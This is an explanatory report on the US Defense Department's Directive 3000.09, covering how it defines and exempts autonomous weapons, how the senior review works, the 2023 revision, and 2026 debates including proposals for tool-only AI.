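# US Directive 3000.09 and the Replicator Initiative: Allowing Autonomous Weapons Through Senior Review

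## Background: autonomy in weapons, the US policy, and the idea of tool-only AI

Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets without further human input. The department (also called the Pentagon and, since September 2025, the Department of War) first issued the directive in November 2012. The reissued text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons, but outside several exempt classes, three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it for operational use.

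In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense who had approved the reissued directive, announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders accept losing them. That November, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023), an Associated Press article, reported that the initiative could put pressure on the Pentagon to settle which lethal autonomous weapons it would field. The Pentagon's interest has grown since. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Officials were still setting it up in early December, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets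 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Selecting and engaging a target

In an attack, a person or a machine detects an object, tracks it, identifies it, chooses it as the target, and strikes it. Software can do much of this work without making a weapon autonomous under the Department of Defense's definition, which covers only weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once a person has activated them. The department defines target selection as the identification of an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Engaging a target means using force against it.

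Autonomy in functions other than choosing targets does not make a weapon autonomous under the definition. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Gregory Allen gave the example of a Pentagon official who wanted hypersonic weapons to use AI to improve their flight. Such a missile could steer itself and still fall outside the definition, as long as people chose its targets. A weapon can also meet the definition without AI, since traditional software is enough for some kinds of target. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, explains in its *Defense Primer* (2026) that the definition depends mainly on what the operator does, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

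Militaries want this ability largely because communications fail. An operator who has lost the link to a drone, through jamming or distance, cannot see its sensor feed or approve a shot. The Congressional Research Service describes operations without such a link as the expected use for lethal autonomous weapons. Militaries also want it for speed, because a crew facing a salvo of incoming missiles may not have time to approve each interception.

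The Pentagon's definition is close to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), calls a weapon autonomous if, after activation, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Typically its sensors detect features such as heat, shape or speed, and its software compares them with a target profile that people defined beforehand. The definition can be hard to apply to a real strike. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. *The New York Times* later reported that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that software on board had then picked out the specific object to hit, which investigators believe was a set of propane tanks. Whether that drone counts as autonomous depends on whether the operators selected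 the target when they chose the station, or only chose where the software would look for one.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion of the subject uses three phrases for the place of the person in an attack.

With a human in the loop, a person selects the target and the weapon attacks only that target. The Congressional Research Service includes "fire and forget" missiles in this category, which the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous. One example is the Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile. The gunner locks the missile's seeker on to a particular tank and launches, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way.

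With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The Pentagon calls such weapons operator-supervised. The Aegis combat system, which defends US Navy ships against aircraft and missiles, can work this way. Scharre (2023) notes in *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated reading of the new directive, that Aegis and the Army's Patriot air-defence system both have several modes with different degrees of autonomy, so "on the loop" describes how a crew is using a weapon as much as the weapon itself.

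With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the engagement. Allen's example is the Harpy, a drone that Israel Aerospace Industries has made for decades and openly describes as an autonomous weapon. In its autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, waiting for radar emissions that match a library of enemy radars stored on board. When it detects a match, it flies at the source to attack it.

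These phrases are shorthand, and Outlook India notes that states have not agreed on them as legal categories. They also do not exactly match the directive's terms. The Department of Defense counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, even though a person can intervene to stop an attack. The machine still chooses the target.

US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people, including some senior officers, believe it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, told reporters that existing policy obliged the military to have a person authorise an engagement at some point in the decision cycle. Two months later General Mike Murray, the four-star head of Army Futures Command, said he thought keeping a person in the decision to use lethal force against another human was well within current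 policy, and a trade publication reported this as official policy. Allen corrected both accounts in a piece published by CSIS, writing that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, and it does not appear in the 2023 text either.

People have misunderstood the directive since it was issued in 2012. *US killer robot policy*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, complained that one early account took the directive as a promise that a human would always decide when a robot kills a person, while other readers saw a ten-year moratorium. The ten-year figure probably comes from an administrative clause in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which said the directive would expire on 21 November 2022, exactly ten years after it took effect, unless officials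 reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years.

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that people exercise this judgment when they weigh the conditions a weapon will meet and decide to use it, and that the weapon may then act by itself. On that reading, a commander who sends a radar-hunting drone into a defined area, knowing what it will attack there, could satisfy the standard without approving any individual strike.

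Pelini, the officer writing requirements for counter-drone defence, thought the policy forbade weapons that it expressly allowed. The directive even exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review when used for that purpose. Allen worried that this misreading would keep Pentagon developers from building systems they were free to build. Campaigners worry instead that the public is reassured by a safeguard that does not exist.

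In July 2026 three members of the House, from both parties, introduced a bill that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, with an exemption for missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because the bill lists these as alternatives, a weapon that a person only supervises, known as having a person on the loop, would seem to satisfy it too.

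### What a directive is

Under the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), which governs how the Pentagon makes its internal rules, a directive establishes policy, delegates authority and assigns responsibilities among the department's components. These include the military services, the combatant commands, the defence agencies and the civilian offices around the secretary. Only the secretary or the deputy secretary can approve a directive, with a narrow exception for organisational charters. Orders to the public or to other parts of the government must go into the Code of Federal Regulations instead. Directive 3000.09 therefore binds the Army and the Navy but places no duty of its own on the CIA, a drone manufacturer or an AI company. It affects companies only through what Pentagon buyers ask for.

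Congress did not enact the directive, so the department's leaders can change it themselves. Under the department's rules, staff must check every year that each policy still agrees with the law and the current administration's policies, and officials should update or cancel a directive within ten years of publication. The secretary can also set policy outside this process by signing a memorandum. A statute is much harder to undo because repeal takes an act of Congress.

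So far Congress has passed legislation about the directive but has not written it into law. A 2023 act requires the secretary to tell the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, but does not let them veto it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress still had to negotiate and pass that bill when it returned from the midterm elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (17 November 2026).

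### The 2012 text and its successor

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the directive, which took effect on 21 November 2012. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the working group that drafted it. The drafters wanted to establish who in the Pentagon is responsible for autonomy in weapons, and to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or things that commanders did not intend to hit. The 2023 version keeps both purposes. The 2012 directive was the first policy that any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013).

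The campaign group had a stake in the matter, having released its own report on the subject with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School two days before the directive came out. The report's publication can hardly have prompted the directive. Under the Pentagon's current rules, checking and approving a new directive takes 160 working days after the drafting is finished, and even a much quicker process in 2012 would have been under way long before the report came out.

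The 2023 version changed many details but kept the core of the policy. Scharre, who went through it paragraph by paragraph, found the standard of human judgment word for word the same and the review process essentially unchanged. The definition of an autonomous weapon differed only in replacing "human operator" with "operator", which had no effect because the glossary defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the new text "revises, but does not radically change" the old one. Allen, writing while the revision was being prepared, thought the first version had got nearly all the important details right and needed only updating and better explanation, but Human Rights Watch considers the policy an inadequate answer to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons, however carefully the Pentagon administers it.

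### Tool-only AI

Some researchers make a similar argument about AI in general. They want developers to build it only as a tool that informs or assists a person, who then decides. A tool-only commitment is a promise or rule that AI will help people choose and act but will not choose and carry out actions itself. The distinction between tools and agents goes back at least to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted AI that acts as an agent with AI that works like Google Maps, which plans a route and leaves the driver to take it or ignore it. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, argued that governments should prevent the building of systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and should steer the industry towards powerful tools. The same year,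 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

None of these is mainly about weapons, but the phrases about the loop show what a tool-only commitment would mean for weapons. It would permit the Javelin, because a soldier chooses the tank, but rule out the Harpy. On a strict reading, it would also rule out Aegis in its automatic modes, because the operator can only interrupt the system and doesn't choose its targets.

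A company can refuse to supply autonomous weapons without committing to build only tool-only AI. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said today's systems were too unreliable, but that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. The refusal limited one use of the company's products for the time being, whereas a tool-only commitment would limit what the company builds.

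Under the US directive, officials decide for each weapon and use whether the weapon may select targets, so the Pentagon does not have to settle whether machines should ever do so. Those who propose tool-only AI, by contrast, want a rule that applies in every case. What happens to that commitment when a state permits autonomy case by case?

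## Which weapons the directive covers and which it exempts

Whether senior officials must approve a weapon depends on whether the directive applies to it, whether it counts as autonomous, and whether it belongs to one of four exempt classes. The answers depend mostly on whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" by itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed to let an operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even after a malfunction. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

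The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition to its target.

An operator can select a group as well as a single object, but the 2012 text did not define a group. If "enemy tanks" had counted as one, an operator could have sent a weapon to hunt any tank it could find and called the weapon semi-autonomous. The 2023 glossary limits a specific target group to a discrete one, such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, and excludes a general class of target or a particular model of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the new text because it directly affects how much autonomy a weapon can have and still count as semi-autonomous.

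The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can select targets, but semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only targets an operator has selected. Some homing missiles find their target after launch, when the seeker switches on and homes in on something within its field of view, which the department calls its acquisition basket. The department counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that only the selected target will be in the basket. The classification therefore depends partly on how crews fire the missile, not just on its hardware.

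Heather Roff, then a research scientist at Arizona State University, asked in a Future of Life Institute article whether "select" meant "detect" or "select". The 2023 glossary partly settles this by defining target selection as the identification of a target for engagement, so a sensor that only detects a tank has not selected it. But software in a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets, which in practice can be very close to selecting them. For example, the software might find a vehicle, label it hostile and display it for the operator, who presses a button to accept. Under the definitions, the operator has selected the target, however briefly he or she looked at it. Whether a brief look is enough falls under the directive's separate standard of human judgment.

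### What lies outside the directive

The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons across the department. It applies to lethal and non-lethal force, and to kinetic force, such as a bullet or a blast, as well as non-kinetic force, such as jamming. Paragraph 1.1.b leaves out:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities;
- unarmed platforms, with or without a crew and however autonomous;
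- unguided munitions;
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire;
- mines;
- unexploded ordnance;
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

Some of the exempt weapons hardly raise the question of autonomy. An unguided shell selects nothing, and an operator steers a wire-guided missile to its target. Mines are a harder case, because an armed mine attacks whatever sets it off with nobody involved, which looks much like selecting and engaging a target. The department avoids the question by excluding mines by name. It does the same with cyberspace capabilities, and the directive gives no reason for either exclusion.

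Because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, it does not cover a surveillance drone that searches an area by itself and reports what it finds. In 2023 the department added an exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems, which may matter more as armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence and suggest targets. A program that gives a commander a list of buildings to strike, but has no connection to the weapons, is arguably not a weapon system. The directive leaves the definition of that term to the department's dictionary.

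### The four exempt classes

Four classes of weapons are within the directive's scope but are exempt from senior review and go through the department's ordinary approval process. They must still meet the directive's requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review. Commanders need senior approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its class.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review whether or not they are lethal. Gubrud (2015) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this allowed weapons intended to kill people, as long as the Pentagon could classify them as semi-autonomous. The 2023 revision partly addresses his objection. A weapon that searches for a type of target can no longer be classified as one attacking a "group", and the exemption now covers only weapons with no intended autonomous mode. A missile that a soldier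 aims at other soldiers still needs no senior review, which is consistent with a policy meant to cover weapons that choose their own targets.

Scharre takes the condition about modes to mean that any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through review, which is true only if no other exemption applies. For example, a separate exemption covers the Navy's Aegis system when it defends its own ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

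The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend installations, ships, vehicles or aircraft with people in them. The weapons must be used for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast, or with too many weapons at once, for a person to deal with them one by one. They may target only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. Since 2023 the weapon no longer has to be located with the people it defends, so a launcher elsewhere on the same network can protect them. Scharre points out that the old requirement gave people physical control of the weapon, letting them shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned.

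Limiting targets to materiel may protect people less than it appears to. Scharre's examples of permitted targets include aircraft and vehicles, which may have crews. A supervised weapon that shot down an attacking jet would be engaging materiel even though it might kill the pilot.

In 2023 the department added an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels" against materiel targets. Previously, mounting a supervised autonomous weapon on a crewless ship needed senior approval. Scharre noticed that the new exemption lacks the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. Read literally, it would let a supervised weapon on a crewless boat select and fire at a single slow-moving vessel that threatened the boat, even if an operator had plenty of time to make the choice. This is odd because it makes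 the department more permissive about defending machines than about defending crews. One possible justification, which the directive does not give, is that a crewless boat has nobody on board to take over if its defences are slow to respond.

The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, even without a supervising operator. The 2012 directive gives some forms of electronic attack as an example. A jammer that selected and disrupted enemy radars by itself would probably qualify.

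All three exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only those that target materiel. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets therefore needs senior review unless the deputy secretary waives that requirement. Human Rights Watch accepts that an exception for local defence may be legitimate, but objects that the Pentagon can still approve autonomous weapons that target people. It also mistakenly describes the supervised defensive weapons as semi-autonomous, which is a separate category in the directive.

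### What the 2023 revision changed

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and made mostly minor clarifications, according to Inside Defense. He is right about the central definition. The table lists the main changes to the scope, definitions and exempt classes.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Acts without further intervention by "a human operator" | Acts without further intervention by "an operator", defined as a person |
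| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group; a class or type of target does not count |
| Semi-autonomous weapons | On uncrewed platforms, must not select new targets if communications fail | No rule on lost communications; exempt only if the weapon has no intended autonomous mode |
| Supervised defence of crewed sites and platforms | Exempt for local defence, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | Exempt against "materiel targets", and the weapon may be elsewhere on a network |
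| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt against materiel targets |
| Systems that are not weapon systems | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

The exemptions changed more than Horowitz's description suggests. Developers can now put supervised defensive weapons on uncrewed vehicles, or at a distance from the people they protect, without senior approval. But the definition of a target group and the condition about autonomous modes probably bring more weapons into review, or at least make it harder to argue that a weapon doesn't need it.

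The 2012 directive required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone would not start choosing targets if it lost contact with its operator. A weapon without this safeguard fell outside the exemption and needed senior review. The 2023 directive deleted this rule. A drone intended to choose targets after losing contact still needs review because it has an autonomous mode, unless another exemption covers it. But designers no longer have an explicit duty to prevent a drone from doing this when nobody intended it to, so the general requirements for testing and minimising failures now have to cover that risk.

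Human Rights Watch objected to a change in the definition of "unintended engagement." The 2012 directive defined it as a use of force that resulted in damage to people or objects that operators did not intend to target, while the 2023 text refers to force "against" such people or objects. Human Rights Watch worried that the new wording left out harm caused indirectly, for example when an attack damages civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official told the group that the aim was to broaden the definition. The objection looks overstated because the full 2023 definition includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, a clause that Human Rights Watch left out of its quotation. However, damage within those limits would not count as an unintended engagement.

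### Five weapons classified

Applying the directive to particular weapons shows how much depends on the way people plan to use them.

A homing missile is guided and armed, so the directive applies to it. If a gunner locks it on to a tank before launch, as with the Javelin, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. A missile that locks on in flight is also semi-autonomous, as long as crews launch it at a target they have selected and use procedures to keep other objects out of the seeker's view. A semi-autonomous weapon can also wait before it strikes. The Council on Foreign Relations gives the example of loitering munitions, which circle until a good moment to strike a target that a person has already designated. If the crew launched a missile to search an area for any ship of a certain type, the missile would be selecting the target, so it would be autonomous and need senior review.

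The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided, close-in ship's gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically. The directive excludes unguided munitions such as its shells, but the gun, radar and software together make up a weapon system that selects and engages targets, so the system is autonomous in its automatic mode. It is exempt from senior review if an operator can stop it and it is defending a crewed ship against fast or massed missile attacks. The Navy would need senior approval to have the same gun target swimmers automatically, because the exemption covers only materiel targets.

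A loitering munition with a switchable target-recognition mode would need senior review, even if most units planned to use only its semi-autonomous mode. In the semi-autonomous mode, an operator marks a vehicle on a screen and the drone dives on it. In the other mode, the drone compares its camera images with a library of tank images and attacks when it finds a match. That mode is autonomous because a model of tank is not a specific target group. The directive requires senior review for weapons with both kinds of mode, and none of the defensive exemptions would cover a weapon sent out to attack tanks. The developer would need approval before formal development and again before fielding.

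A developer could instead build the drone without the recognition mode and add it later in a software update. Turning a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one also requires review, but the review would happen only if someone in the programme recognised what the update does. The department's flow chart is slightly less clear on this point than the directive's text. It exempts weapons "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous, and a programme office might read that as covering a drone whose autonomous mode it had promised not to switch on.

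An interceptor drone guarding a deployed uncrewed boat launches from the boat, picks out approaching attack drones and rams them, while an operator ashore watches and can call it off. The interceptor is autonomous because it chooses which drones to hit. It would have needed senior review under the 2012 directive, but the 2023 version exempts it because it is operator-supervised, attacks only materiel and defends a deployed uncrewed vessel.

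The exemption is harder to apply if the enemy jams the link to the operator. An operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can end engagements even if the weapon fails, and the glossary lists jamming among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, an interceptor that kept attacking after losing contact would not meet the definition and would need senior review. One that stopped attacking when the link failed would have a better claim to the exemption, but would be less useful as a defence.

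The directive excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, even those whose attacks have physical effects. It therefore does not cover a program that enters an enemy's network, decides by itself which machines to disable and disables them, although in ordinary language that program selects and engages targets. The exclusion applies whether or not an operator supervises the program. Other rules on cyber operations may still constrain the program. Software that selects targets for an armed drone does come under the directive because it is part of a weapon system.

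### Update or overhaul

In 2026 the administration ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days, which reopened debate over its definitions. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they needed only an update, but warned that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. Public statements that summer support his warning. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Allen had corrected much the same misreading before the 2023 revision. Small Wars Journal (2026) said the revision might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk weapons while retaining "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems", but the directive contains no such requirements.

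There are good reasons to keep the central definition. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a law article, calls the "select and engage" formula the predominant view and finds versions of it in the definitions of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and critics of these weapons. If the Pentagon adopted a different one, its officials would be discussing a different set of weapons from their counterparts in international talks. The formula has also aged well because it does not depend on the technology. In his CSIS article, Allen said that the department and the congressionally chartered National Security Commission on AI agreed with him that the directive needed no broad rewrite. He wanted officials to define newer terms such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems", which comes from a 2021 memorandum by Hicks and has no entry in the 2023 glossary.

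One complaint is that the definition is too broad, since it covers decades-old systems as well as futuristic ones and can put a close-in gun in the same category as a drone that uses machine learning. The exemptions largely address this, because the gun avoids senior review and the drone usually doesn't. Another approach is to regulate AI in weapons directly. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), which argues for meaningful human control, mostly uses "AI-enabled" and "autonomous" interchangeably, partly to avoid assessing how autonomous each system is. That is convenient in an article but would be a poor basis for review, because a rule based on AI would miss a radar-hunting drone that relied on traditional software and would catch a missile that used AI only to steer.

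The semi-autonomous category poses the more serious problem. A House Armed Services subcommittee has sought controls on AI used for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such software can shape a decision to attack without meeting the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine is moving further in this direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026 that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Under the directive's definitions, that could be true even if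 software proposed every target, as long as a person accepted each one.

The department could address this without an overhaul. In 2023 it dealt with a similar ambiguity by defining "specific target group", and it could now define what an operator must know and do to have selected a target. A program that presented targets faster than anyone could assess them would then count as autonomous when connected to a weapon. Those who want to ban some autonomous weapons would still object, but more to what the Pentagon permits than to how it defines the weapons.

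Congress may also write its own definitions. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and has a separate section of definitions. If the bill became law, the Pentagon could no longer change those definitions by reissuing the directive.

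## How the senior review works and what is known of its use

A non-exempt autonomous weapon needs two approvals, one before development and one before fielding, each from three officials. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

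The 2012 directive gave both decisions to the same three officials. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, traces the change to 2018, when the department split one of their offices in two. The 2012 version also required approval at a slightly higher level. Allen's article for CSIS lists the chairman of the Joint Chiefs among the officials who had to sign.

Any one of the three can block a weapon. The directive sets no deadline for their decision and does not require them to publish or explain it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A Pentagon announcement carried by DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme, described the review as "something more" than the testing and oversight that every weapon goes through.

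### How a weapon reaches the officials

Early research does not need senior approval. Horowitz, the official who led the revision, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. The article describes this work as laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. A Pentagon laboratory can therefore build an autonomous strike drone and fly it in an experiment without the under secretaries' approval.

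The requirement begins with formal development, which for the largest programmes starts at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a weapon for production. For other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the phase for maturing the technology. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. This includes prototypes, so a service cannot avoid the second approval by giving troops a weapon for combat and calling it a prototype. The 2012 directive defined neither formal development nor fielding.

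The directive requires both approvals if the department is to develop a weapon and then field it. Under this wording, a weapon that a company developed with its own money and sold to the Pentagon as a finished product might need approval only before fielding, because there might be no formal development for officials to approve.

Before 2023 a programme could go through the acquisition process without anyone having to ask if it needed senior review. The new directive requires the under secretary for acquisition to make programmes record any decision that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box for officials to check. The record should make the review harder to overlook, but the directive does not specify who verifies that the decision was right. Human Rights Watch asked the department to clarify which person or agency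 decides when a weapon needs review.

The 2023 directive also added a one-page flow chart to help with that decision. Allen had drawn a similar chart in 2022 and urged the department to publish one. The official chart has four questions. One covers weapons that fall within an earlier approval or that the department intends to use only as semi-autonomous weapons. The others match the exemptions for defending crewed sites and platforms, defending uncrewed vehicles, and using non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. If the answer to any question is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process. Otherwise, it goes to the senior officials.

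The chart shows only two results of a review: the programme proceeds, or it must not develop or field the weapon. Officials could presumably also send a proposal back for more work or approve it with conditions, since nothing in the text prevents them. The chart also leaves out the waiver.

The 2023 directive created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which a programme office can ask for help when it is unsure of the answers. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational testing, and four parts of the Joint Staff, including the chairman's legal counsel. The under secretary for policy appoints the chair and approves the charter. The Army, Navy and Air Force have no seats of their own, which makes sense because they sponsor most of the weapons.

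The group advises the services and agencies, when they ask, on whether a weapon needs review and what problems the review might raise. It also supports the senior officials during the review but does not make the decision. Horowitz called it a "clearing house" for people who want to know whether their systems fall under the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Because the group gives this advice only on request, a programme office that wrongly believes its weapon is exempt may never consult it.

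If a weapon needs review, its sponsor sends a request to the under secretary for policy through the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz then directed. Scharre says the 2012 directive did not make clear where a sponsor should apply or even where to ask whether a review was necessary.

### What the officials must verify

The directive lists seven criteria for each approval. The table groups them by subject.

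| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training let them do so and follow the law of war |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate criterion |
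| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risks to them | No separate criterion |
| Failures and interference | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | The safeguards are in place, and the sponsor monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that developers can reprogram it quickly |
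| Training | No separate criterion | Operators and commanders have training, procedures and doctrine that explain the weapon's limits |
| Controls | No separate criterion | Trained operators can readily understand the controls and the weapon's status |
| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles and strategy | The use of AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

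Officials judge a design and a set of plans before development, then a finished weapon and the people trained to use it before fielding. The criteria on time and area and on risks to non-targets appear only in the list for development, when there is no finished weapon to measure. The directive's general policy partly makes up for this by requiring that testing of every weapon give enough confidence that it will stay within its limits of time and area. Before fielding, officials would consider the risk to non-targets mainly through the test results and the legal review.

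Scharre considers the criterion on non-targets an important addition, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. The geographic limit was also new in 2023, and he reads it to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum time or area. The limits only have to match what commanders and operators intend, and a commander could intend a weapon to search a very large area for many hours.

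The directive allows for some failures. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but gives no figure. The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre thought would help settle how safe an autonomous weapon has to be. Without such thresholds, the answer depends on the judgment of the three officials reviewing the weapon at the time.

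Even when a weapon is exempt from senior review, the service or agency acquiring it must ensure that lawyers examine whether it is consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. The department's general counsel coordinates the legal review of weapons that need senior approval. These legal reviews cover the weapon and its intended use. The people who order a particular strike must still judge whether it is lawful, and the directive separately requires them to follow the law of war.

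These criteria may not last, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders a revision of the directive within 90 days and calls for annual reviews.

### When a modified weapon needs a new review

Under the 2023 directive, an approved weapon needs both approvals again if a change makes it substantially different, so that it falls outside the scope of what the officials approved. The directive names five kinds of change that can do this: changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, or targets, or to the countermeasures that the enemy is likely to use. A non-autonomous weapon that becomes autonomous through a modification also needs both approvals, unless an exemption applies.

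Human Rights Watch connects these rules to an old criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. Scharre calls the rule on modified weapons "particularly consequential". Its practical effect will depend on how officials word each approval. If they approve a drone for use against military vehicles in any terrain, later changes will rarely need a new review, but if they approve it for use against two models of air-defence radar in open country, almost any extension will.

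Machine learning complicates the review. Developers update such software by retraining it on new data, perhaps every few weeks in a war, and this changes the algorithm each time. In his 2022 article for CSIS, Allen warned that if every retraining needed a new review, an already formidable process could become impossible to complete. He suggested that officials instead approve the developer's method for producing training data and testing updates, and specify in advance which new features would need another review. He wrote that car regulators handle software updates in a similar way.

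The 2023 text doesn't mention retraining. Its requirement that a change be substantial probably exempts routine updates, but the text doesn't say who decides whether an update is routine. Before fielding, the developer must show that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly, so a sponsor has to promise rapid software changes while staying within an approval that some of those changes could exceed. Allen's suggestion would resolve this conflict, and officials could follow it in the wording of an approval without amending the directive.

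### Example: a strike drone that finds its own targets

Suppose the Army wants a small, attritable drone that destroys itself when it attacks. A soldier marks a square on a map, six kilometres on each side, and sets a 20-minute limit. The drone flies to the square and searches it for self-propelled guns (artillery mounted on armoured vehicles). It dives on the first vehicle that its software matches to that type, without needing a radio link. If it finds none in time, it disarms its warhead and crashes. The review matters most for weapons of roughly this kind.

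The drone is autonomous and falls under none of the exemptions, just like a loitering munition that hunts for a type of tank. Its low price doesn't matter because the directive has no exemption for cheap weapons.

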